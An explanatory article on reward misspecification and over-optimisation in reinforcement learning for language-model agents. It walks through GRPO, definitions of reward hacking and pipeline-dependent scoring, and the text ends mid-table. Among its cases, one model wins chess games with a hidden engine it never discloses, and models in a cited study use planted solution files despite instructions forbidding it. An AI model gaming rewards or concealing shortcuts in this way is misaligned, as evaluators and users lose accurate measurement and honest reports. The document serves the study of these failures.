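# Reward misspecification and over-optimisation in reinforcement learning for agent tasks without a verifiable signal

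## How agents are trained by reinforcement, and what counts as a verifiable signal

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, apply it after a model has learned to predict text. They increasingly use it to train agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with software tools.

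The reward is a number that, for some tasks, a computer can calculate from a known answer. Many other tasks, such as answering a customer or writing a research report, have no known answer, so the developer has to use an imperfect score instead. The score is misspecified if it ranks some behaviours differently from how the developer would. Training over-optimises the score when raising it further gives the developer less of what they wanted.

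### An agent and its reward

Wolfe's *Agentic RL* defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Some of the text the model writes consists of tool calls, which are formatted requests to search, run code or change a database record. Software around the model carries out each request and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit.

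*How Top AI Labs Are Building RL Agents in 2026*, a tutorial for practitioners from Daily Dose of DS, gives the example of a customer who asks a support agent about the refund policy. A retrieval system finds a passage saying that the company gives refunds within 30 days of purchase, that it gives none for digital products after download, and that customers start a claim by emailing a certain address. The agent has instructions to answer only from that passage.

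The model in this example is the policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The smallest action is a single token (a word or part of one), and a series of tokens makes up a sentence or a tool call. The model samples its actions from these probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently on different attempts. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the customer's message through the search and its result to the final reply. The pipeline is everything around the model that shapes the trajectory: the standing instructions or "system prompt", the tools, the retrieval system, the agent software, the logging and the grading code. A change in the pipeline, such as a new document collection, can alter the trajectories even if the policy does not change.

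A scoring function turns each trajectory into a number. How good the reply is by the company's actual aims is the true reward, which nobody may be able to measure. The score that training uses in its place is the proxy reward. In symbols, training looks for the model weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

the average score R(τ) over trajectories τ that the policy produces. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, sort the field's many algorithms by which of two quantities they modify: the probability of a trajectory or its reward. Apart from the choice of tasks, R is the only place in the formula where the designer's wishes enter.

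### One step of training

The most common algorithm for training agents, according to Wolfe, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network called a critic, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the score an attempt would ordinarily get. GRPO replaces the critic by having the policy attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with one another.

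A step begins with sampling. For *DeepSeekMath* the researchers drew 64 attempts per question; for the later model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) they drew 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The scoring function then grades every attempt, and the algorithm converts each score r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the support agent writes four replies to the refund question. One states the policy correctly in three short sentences. Another gives the same facts at greater length. Another adds a 90-day store credit and a telephone hotline, neither of which appears in the passage. The last tells the customer to look at the website. A scoring function that rewards accurate, complete answers gives these replies 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so the deviations are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Each squared deviation is 0.25, their average is 0.25, and its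 square root, the standard deviation, is 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Shen and colleagues divide by the group size when they compute the standard deviation, as here. Code that divides by the group size minus one gives ±0.87.)

The update makes the tokens in the two accurate replies more likely and those in the other two less likely. Every token in a trajectory gets the same advantage, so a sensible search query that preceded a bad reply also becomes less likely. Developers commonly exclude the text that tools return from the update, since the model did not write it. A clipping rule also removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one update. Training therefore takes many small updates. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in the R1 series, for 10,400 steps.

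Adding a constant to all the scores does not change the advantages. If the four replies get 11, 11, 10 and 10, the mean rises to 10.5, but the deviations remain ±0.5 and the advantages remain +1, +1, −1 and −1. In general, (r + c) − (mean + c) = r − mean, and the shift does not change the standard deviation. A grader that scores every reply too high by the same amount therefore does no harm under GRPO. However, in a group of four poor replies, the least poor still get positive advantages, because GRPO scores each reply relative to its group and not against a fixed standard.

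What matters is how the scores differ within the group. As Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, point out in work on machine translation, GRPO reinforces an attempt only if it beats the group average, so a scoring function that puts two attempts in the wrong order pushes the policy the wrong way. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing, however much the attempts differ in quality. (Implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

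Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 also produce advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. A difference that may be only noise in the grader therefore moves the policy as strongly as the difference between right and wrong. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) raises this objection to GRPO, arguing that with continuous scores the spread can vary between groups by orders of magnitude, and normalisation can give uninformative groups too much weight. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

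Some developers have gone back to PPO for long tasks. *T1* (2026) first trained its terminal agent with GRPO, but switched to PPO after the agent solved 46 of 89 test tasks at both step 10 and step 20. Two early measurements are weak evidence, but Wolfe reports that the developers of GLM-5.2 also switched, because their software split very long trajectories into varying numbers of pieces, which made the groups uneven. PPO compares each attempt with a critic's prediction instead of with other attempts at the same task. It still maximises whatever score it receives, so it also learns the wrong behaviour when the scoring function is faulty.

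Experiments on imperfect rewards also often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. Researchers estimate it by sampling replies from the trained policy, dividing each reply's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. If the starting policy chose evenly between two replies and the trained policy always gives the same one, that reply has become twice as probable, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

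Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy from the objective, which penalises the policy for moving away from the reference. Language-model training has used this penalty since at least *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and OpenAI's researchers used it explicitly to counter over-optimisation in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Recent practice is looser. For R1, DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the model close to its starting point. The *AgentMath* team left the penalty out to encourage exploration.

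### Three sources of reward

The algorithm accepts any number as a score. Over time, developers have taken these scores from three kinds of source, and they still use the older kinds alongside the newer ones.

Human preference came first. People cannot grade hundreds of thousands of training attempts, so researchers had them compare a smaller set and trained a reward model, a network that predicts their choices. In the 2019 work, people picked the best of four texts; in OpenAI's 2022 work, they ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A standard formula gives the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the reward model's score and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. If A scores one point higher than B, a person would prefer A about 73% of the time. Researchers then train the policy on the reward model's scores, without a person grading each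 attempt.

For mathematics and code, developers found that they did not need a reward model to predict the quality of an answer. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a project to build open language models, researchers replaced the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. They called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and applied it to about 30,000 prompts, which included school and competition mathematics problems with known answers and instructions whose fulfilment a program can test. DeepSeek took the approach much further with R1-Zero, whose reward combined correctness with a check on format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

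*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains that suit this method: mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proof, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner. Much of the work people want from agents lies outside that list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of written grading criteria, reports that the central challenge for verifiable rewards is that no program can verify correctness for the vast majority of real-world tasks.

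For these remaining tasks, developers either write scoring code by hand, with partial credit for things like using the retrieved passage or being concise, or use a judge. A judge is a language model that reads an answer or a whole trajectory and scores it, often using a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. DeepSeek-V3.2 combined the newer reward sources in a single training stage, with rules scoring the outcomes of reasoning and agent tasks and a judge scoring general tasks using a separate rubric for each prompt.

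### Verifiability belongs to the outcome

A ground-truth check tests success without relying on the scoring function, for example by comparing the agent's result with an answer key or a database. A verifiable signal is a reward computed from such a check. The code that makes the comparison may contain mistakes, but anyone can check its output against the key or database, which is separate from the code.

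Daily Dose of DS observes that whether a task has a verifiable signal depends on its outcome, not on whether the model acts as an agent. Customer service has some outcomes that can be verified and some that can't. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), agents handle airline bookings and shop orders for simulated customers. At the end of a conversation, a program compares the database with its correct final state and checks that the agent told the customer certain required facts, such as the amount of a refund. The database comparison settles whether the agent made the right booking, even if the agent took dozens of steps through an unpredictable conversation. There is no similar record for testing whether a reply was helpful.

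Even the booking task has a verifiable signal partly because the researchers designed it to have one. They rewrote each customer's instructions until only one final database state was possible, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. Real customers, however, change their minds and accept alternatives. Yao and colleagues also concede that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent can process a return without first getting the confirmation that the shop's rules require. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that checking only the final state ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

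Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree. The table sets out five agent tasks, from the most to the least checkable.

| Agent task | What a ground-truth check can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find a single fact by web search | Whether the answer matches a stored one | Little, if the stored answer is correct and unique |
| Change a flight booking | Whether the database ends in the right state | Whether the agent asked before acting, and how it treated the customer |
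| Repair a fault in a program | Whether the failing tests now pass and the others still do | Cases that the tests omit, and whether the code is easy to maintain |
| Answer a refund question from retrieved text | Whether particular facts appear in the reply | Whether everything else in the reply is true, and whether it helps |
| Write a research report | At most, some isolated facts and citations | Coverage, reasoning, balance and clarity |

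Passing tests only partly verifies that code is correct. DeepSeek collected more than 24,000 software-repair tasks for V3.2 and accepted a test environment only if the known correct repair made failing tests pass and broke none that had passed before. This check shows that the tests can recognise a correct repair, but not that they reject every incorrect one, so a model can still find incorrect code that passes.

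A text search can't fully check answers to the refund question, even though the passage contains definite facts. A program that searches for "30 days" will find the phrase in the accurate answers and also in the one that invents a store credit and a hotline. To catch the invention, the scoring function has to judge whether the meaning of each further statement follows from the passage. Scoring research reports depends almost entirely on judgement. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge reads the report once for each criterion and gives it a whole number from 0 to 4, which the researchers divide by 4 to get a score between 0 and 1. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, similarly distinguishes between short, well-defined answers, where exact matching works, and open-ended ones, where it struggles.

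Developers can make a task easier to verify by asking for something narrower. DeepSeek had an agent generate thousands of tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check. One is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou in which no hotel or restaurant repeats and the limit on restaurant spending depends on the price of the hotel. A short program can check whether an itinerary meets every condition, but not whether anyone would enjoy the trip, so the agent learns from this reward only to satisfy conditions.

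DeepSeek was at first cautious about tasks that could not be narrowed in this way. It wrote in the R1 paper that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through behaviour that does not serve the real aim. By the end of 2025, the company was training V3.2 for thousands of steps on a mixture that included tasks graded by rubric. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) team likewise relied on a verifier's score for the outcome in every domain, training separate models for search, knowledge work, tool use and other domains before merging them.

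## Misspecification, grading errors and over-optimisation: three different faults

When training on an imperfect score produces bad behaviour, the cause may be the rule the developer chose, a mistake in the program that applies the rule, or the amount of training. Researchers often use one name for all three. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists over-optimisation, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. The distinctions matter because a developer has to rewrite a bad rule, debug a broken program and, where neither is possible, stop training sooner.

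A score is misspecified if it works as its designer meant but ranks some behaviours differently from the true reward. A grading error occurs when the scoring function fails to compute what its designer meant. To tell them apart, the designer can apply the intended rule by hand to a trajectory. If the result differs from the program's score, there is a grading error. If the two agree but the score still doesn't match the designer's aims, the rule is misspecified. Over-optimisation is a stage of training, rather than a property of the score, in which the true reward falls as the score rises.

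### A boat that did not race and a reward with the wrong sign

The classic case of misspecification comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. They used the score as the reward because they assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

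The game counted the targets correctly, so there was no grading error. The mistake was to treat the count as a measure of racing. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which rewards steps towards a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the reward for each step is the change in some fixed measure of progress. If the boat had gained points for moving forward along the course and lost the same number for moving back, circling back to the same spot would have earned nothing.

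A project three years later had both a grading error and a misspecified reward. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training a language model on a reward model of human choices. While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training finished.

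The misspecified reward in that project was for summaries. The researchers told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. Raters who wanted to work fast could approve a copied sentence almost at once, and the model learned to copy. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, against 96.7% in the human-written summaries. Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 correct, compared with 6 of 30 before the training. But they thought the human-written summaries captured the message better, and the raters disagreed. The model copied because the reward followed the raters' choices, which differed from what the researchers wanted, and not because of a bug.

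### When over-optimisation occurs

Over-optimisation can occur only if the score is flawed. If the proxy reward ranked all policies in the same order as the true reward, raising the proxy could never lower the true reward. Misspecification or grading errors alone can make over-optimisation possible, but neither always leads to it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied grading errors by planting mistakes in a correct checker and using it to train small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. One version of the checker rejected right answers that contained a common formatting symbol. The models stopped using the symbol and reached about the same accuracy as with the clean checker, but took longer. Another version accepted any output containing the word "python". The models learned to write something resembling Python code, followed by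 an invented result. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), accuracy ended at 0.6% with this checker and 85.6% with the clean one. The intended rule, to reward right answers, was correct in both versions.

Misspecification can also occur without over-optimisation. Gupta and Joshi report a study of code generation in which the unit tests accepted some incorrect programs. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. Training had not, or had not yet, moved the policy towards incorrect programs that passed the tests.

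Weak tests can be a misspecified rule or a grading error, depending on what the developer meant to reward. If the developer meant to reward any program that passes the tests, the grading code implements the rule correctly, but the rule is too loose. If the developer meant to reward only correct programs, the grading code fails to implement the rule. Gupta and Joshi point out a similar choice in mathematics, where a right answer reached by faulty reasoning is a false positive only if the reward was meant to reflect the reasoning. Developers can settle such cases if they have written down the intended rule separately from the code; otherwise, they may be unable to.

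### Random noise and goal misgeneralisation

Some errors in a score are random. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, among answers of equal correctness, its probability does not depend on the task or on what the model wrote. Let *a* be the false-positive rate and *b* the share of right answers that the scoring function rejects. A wrong answer then scores *a* on average and a right answer scores 1 − *b*, so

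average score = a + (1 − a − b) × accuracy.

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, wrong answers average 0.2 and right ones 0.7. The gap is half what a perfect checker would give, but the policy can still raise its average score only by being right more often. Random noise therefore weakens the signal but still favours right answers, as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the policy can learn nothing from the score, and above 1 training favours wrong answers.

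Experiments mostly agree with the formula. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems when researchers reversed the reward for 40% of the questions, and 75.85% when they reversed none. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Tolerance of noise therefore also depends on the model.

Systematic errors depend on what the model writes, so the policy can learn to trigger them, and their frequency can change greatly during training. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker accept answers that were merely close to the right number, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every attempt then got the full reward, which left no differences within groups for the policy to learn from, and accuracy stalled. They also found that training can collapse completely even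 when the initial false-positive rate is very low. Auditing a scoring function before training may therefore give little warning. Misspecification is always systematic because the rule itself favours certain behaviour, whereas grading errors can also be random.

Goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, can occur when the score was right throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too. It avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent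 learned to run to the end of a game level, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin when researchers put it somewhere else.

A developer can tell this problem apart from a faulty reward by scoring the bad trajectory. The reward was at fault for the boat, which scored high for circling, but not for the agent that followed the wrong bot, which scored low. The repair also differs. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues built, agents gathered apples and picked up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and learned to go for the apples. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can affect one system, when a developer specifies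 the goal imperfectly and the policy then generalises badly from it.

### Skalse's definition: no change of policy can do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

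If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable: no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or does not.

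That proviso matters because a robot may choose at random, as a language model does when it samples its words. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen, cleans the bedroom 90% of the time and never cleans the attic. It earns 0.9 in proxy reward and 1.9 in true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1. The proxy is therefore hackable when the robot can vary its probabilities, even though it was safe when the robot had only eight possible plans.

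Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. A stationary policy is one whose action probabilities depend only on the current situation. Over the set of all stationary policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward, meaning that it puts all policies in the same order, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same amount. The reason is that average reward is a weighted sum,

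J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is in effect a price list for actions. Unless two price lists are equivalent, there is some exchange of one action for another that gains on the first list and loses on the second. A policy that can adjust its probabilities by small amounts in every direction can make that exchange. Considering only policies that are close to the best by the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because small adjustments in every direction remain possible.

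For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single straight line. Sampling gives a language model a continuous range of policies, so the finite result provides little assurance that such a proxy exists for it. The impossibility result does not strictly apply either, because a network with a fixed number of weights cannot adjust every probability independently.

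The definition is also stricter than most practical purposes require. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy's only error is to give a low score to some good behaviour, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition requires only that some change of policy could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, although Wang and colleagues summarise it as the regime in which optimising the proxy lowers the true reward. Nearly every proxy for an agent task is hackable in this sense, including those that have been used to train useful agents.

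### Laidlaw's definition: a fall below the reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition that separates reasonable proxies from unrelated numbers, and harmful results from mediocre ones. They argue that a reward designer usually imagines a normal range of behaviour and picks a score that tracks the goal within it. They represent that range by a reference policy, called the base policy. For a language model, this would be the model before reinforcement learning.

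A score R̃ counts as a proxy for the true reward R if the two correlate positively over the actions that the reference policy takes in the situations it meets:

r = E[(R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ(R̃) × (R − mean of R)/σ(R)] > 0,

where the average E, the means and the standard deviations σ all come from the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

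J_true(optimised policy) < J_true(reference policy).

One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward was short journey times, and the proxy was average speed. With ordinary drivers the two go together. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps of a motorway, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the reference policy to −57,380. The true reward also fell below the reference level in simulations of insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions, in a small grid world, and in a language-model experiment with a larger reward model as the true reward. In all five cases the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but the correlation broke down in situations that were rare under that policy, such as cars stopping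 indefinitely on an on-ramp.

The two definitions classify some cases differently. OpenAI's reward with the reversed sign is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not count it as a proxy, and they exclude the negative of the true reward for that reason. Or suppose training raises an agent's true reward from 50 to 70, then lowers it to 60 while the proxy score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it hacking, because 60 is still better than the starting point. Their threshold is useful for deciding whether to deploy the trained model or the original one, but less useful for deciding when to stop training.

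Even if a proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, the two may still differ by any amount on behaviour that the policy never produces. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point this out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, and add that hard optimisation is likely to lead to such behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy therefore keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy.

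### How a pipeline change can remove the correlation

The correlation between score and true reward depends on which trajectories occur, and these depend on the pipeline as well as the policy. A pipeline change can therefore eliminate the correlation even if nobody edits the scoring code.

The support agent from the refund example has a scoring function that gives 1 to a reply that quotes a retrieved passage and 0 to any other. The true reward is 1 if the answer is right. The figures here are invented. At first the search covers only current company policies. Then the company adds its archive, and the search often returns expired policies. The agent does not change, and it still quotes a passage in 60 of every 100 replies.

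| Reply | Score | True reward | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a passage, answer right | 1 | 1 | 54 | 24 |
| Quotes a passage, answer wrong | 1 | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| Quotes nothing, answer right | 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Quotes nothing, answer wrong | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| *Average score* | | | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *Average true reward* | | | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| *Correlation* | | | 0.53 | 0 |

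Before the change, 90% of replies with a quotation were right, compared with 40% of replies without one. Afterwards, 40% of both were right, so a quotation no longer indicated whether the answer was right. The average score was 0.60 in both periods, so a developer who monitors only the average will not notice the change.

Training on this score teaches the agent to quote more often. If the agent learned to quote every time, and replies with a quotation were right as often as before, the true reward would have risen from 0.70 to 0.90 in the old pipeline. In the new one, it would stay at 0.40 while the score rose from 0.60 to 1. If the archive were a little worse, so that only 30% of replies with a quotation were right, the same training would lower the true reward from 0.34 to 0.30.

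In the terms used here, the pipeline change turned a tolerable rule into a badly misspecified one. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires a positive correlation, the score is no longer a proxy at all. A different change could have caused a grading error instead. If the new search system had marked its passages in a format the scoring code did not recognise, good quotations would have scored 0, contrary to what the author meant.

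*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* generalises the argument. It holds the reward fixed and varies the transition model, which is the probability of each next situation after each action. Two transition models are "exploitable" if some policy does better than another under one model and worse under the other. The paper is about agents that train in inaccurate simulations, but the transition model also changes when a search tool returns different passages for the same query. With the worse archive, always quoting becomes the worse policy instead of the better one. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, apart from degenerate cases. Even for small sets of policies, it found no general guarantee that a harmless alternative exists, whereas there is such a guarantee for rewards.

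### A hard case: chess with an engine

Both definitions take the true reward as given. An experiment from November 2026 shows why this assumption matters. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated Dean Valentine's test in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra plays White against a strong chess program. The prompt said that the evaluators wanted to measure "your ability" to beat the best chess algorithms, and that only a win would score. Astra could access the chess engine Stockfish and used it in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one. It never disclosed in its final output that it had used the engine.

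Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file, which defined them as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine and lost all five. Hoang then searched through 41 other wordings and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" alone cut engine use to 1 game in 10. With a file containing only the words "Your own knowledge.", Astra used the engine in 3 games out of 10. The samples are small, and zero uses in five games is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%, but the difference from 20 out of 20 is too large to be due to chance.

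Hoang reads the result as evidence that the specification was ambiguous. A model trained to use tools could plausibly count the available tools as part of its ability, and Astra stopped using the engine once the wording excluded that reading. On this view, Astra failed to infer an unstated rule rather than knowingly breaking one. The evidence is not conclusive, because a clearer rule might also deter a model that had understood the vague one.

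There is also a case for calling it hacking. Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the player chooses its own moves. The prompt listed Python and a chess library as available, but not the engine. The model did not mention the engine in any of the 20 games, which is hard to explain as an innocent misunderstanding, though nobody had asked for disclosure. Brendan Long, commenting on the post, objected that an evaluator can try every phrasing until one works, while someone using an AI system for a real task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. Clear wording may not be enough either. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file with the solution, in three puzzle games and tested five models. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced the use of the shortcuts but did not end it, and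 most models used them more as the puzzles got harder.

The formal definitions do not settle which of these readings is correct. If the evaluators' true reward is a win by any available means, using the engine is not hacking. If it is an honest measurement of the model's own play, the score is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because it ranks an engine-assisted win above an unaided loss and the true reward ranks them the other way round. The test's stated purpose favours the second description of the true reward, so the score is misspecified, whatever Astra understood. The evaluators could repair the score by giving no credit for games with engine use, or they could remove the engine from the machine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats flawed rewards and under-constrained environments as separate categories but calls the boundary fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together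 specify a task.

Rewording the prompt fixes neither. Hoang's experiment involved no training, but a developer could use the ten games with the "own reasoning" prompt as one group in GRPO. The model won one game, presumably the one in which it used the engine, and lost the other nine. The mean score is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the win gets an advantage of +3 and each loss gets −0.33. Training would therefore reinforce using the engine and discourage the play in the nine games where the model did as the prompt asked.

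## Why hand-written scoring functions depend on the pipeline they were written for

Counting wins in the chess experiment would have fairly measured the model's own play if nobody had installed an engine on the machine. Companies that make training tools, and newsletters that promote them, argue that all hand-written scoring code for agents depends on its surroundings in this way. According to Daily Dose of DS, a developer who changes the retrieval pipeline, adds a tool or modifies the system prompt has to rewrite the reward function. Another issue of the newsletter, *Karpathy's Prediction About RL is Coming True Now!*, says that hand-coded scoring takes days to write and "breaks every time the pipeline changes". *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a paper on coordinating several agents, similarly argues that developers tailor reward functions to specific environments, whereas a description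 such as "efficient collaboration" applies equally to a warehouse, a kitchen or a construction site.

Some of the people who make this claim profit from it. Both issues of the newsletter recommend RULER, a tool from the company OpenPipe that replaces scoring code with a judge. OpenPipe's documentation, *RULER*, advertises development two to three times faster than with hand-crafted rewards. In the launch post, *Show HN*, co-founder Kyle Corbitt (kcorbitt) called the need for a task-specific reward function one of the biggest challenges in applying reinforcement learning to a new task. W&B, which offers RULER within a commercial training service, contrasts one line of code with "50+ lines of careful scoring logic".

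The claim may still be true, but it is best treated as a hypothesis. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, found audits of the programs that check agents' work but no studies of what happens when developers train agents on them. The case for it therefore rests mainly on an argument, company reports and experiments in related settings.

### The argument

Hand-written scoring functions measure success indirectly, by checking for traces it usually leaves, such as a phrase in the reply, a filled field, the name of a tool in the log, or an event that ends the episode. The pipeline helps produce these traces, so if it changes, equally good work can leave different traces and receive a different score.

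In symbols, let *b* be what the agent does for the customer, *P* the pipeline and *t* the recorded traces. Then

t = g(b, P) and score = f(t) = f(g(b, P)).

The author writes and tests the scoring function *f* while the pipeline *P* is fixed. Changing *P* may also change *g*, and *f* then no longer gives the same number for the same *b*. The archive of expired policies in the earlier example had the opposite effect. The average score stayed at 0.60 while the quality of the answers fell.

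A pipeline change affects the score only if it alters a trace that the code checks, so this argument does not show that every change does harm. Under GRPO, a shift that is equal across a group of attempts cancels out, so the change affects training only if it shifts some attempts' scores more than others. The damage comes when good and bad replies lose different amounts.

### A customer agent under three changes

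The following example is an illustration with invented tests and texts, apart from the weights, which come from sample code by Daily Dose of DS. A support agent answers from a passage that a search returns. Its scoring code adds up four parts:

- 0.4 for using the context, if at least half of the reply's words occur in the passage
- 0.3 for making no unsupported claim, if every number in the reply occurs in the passage
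- 0.2 for completeness, if the reply contains what that type of question requires: for refunds, a number of days and some form of the word "download"; for orders, a delivery date
- 0.1 for brevity, if the reply has at most 12 words

The passage reads: "We give refunds within 30 days of purchase. Digital products are not refundable after download." The agent sometimes gives a short paraphrase: "Refunds within 30 days of purchase, except downloaded digital products." Eight of its ten words occur in the passage, and it passes the other three tests, so it scores 1.0. At other times the agent copies the whole passage, which scores 0.9 because 15 words is too long.

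The company then changes its retrieval system to return reworded summaries. The agent's source text is now: "Buyers can get their money back for up to 30 days after ordering. Downloads are final." The agent gives the same short paraphrase, which is as accurate and useful as before. But only two of its ten words, "30" and "days", occur in the summary, so the reply loses 0.4 points and scores 0.6. A reply that copies the summary still scores 0.9.

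Next, the company adds a tool that looks up orders. A customer asks where an order is, and the agent calls the tool and replies, "Your order will arrive on 9 June." The scoring code counts only the retrieved passage as context, and the search has again returned the refund summary, which contains none of the reply's words and no number 9. The correct answer therefore earns only the points for completeness and brevity. The refusal "Sorry, I cannot help with that" passes the test for unsupported claims because it contains no numbers.

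| Pipeline | Reply | Context | No unsupported claim | Complete | Brief | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
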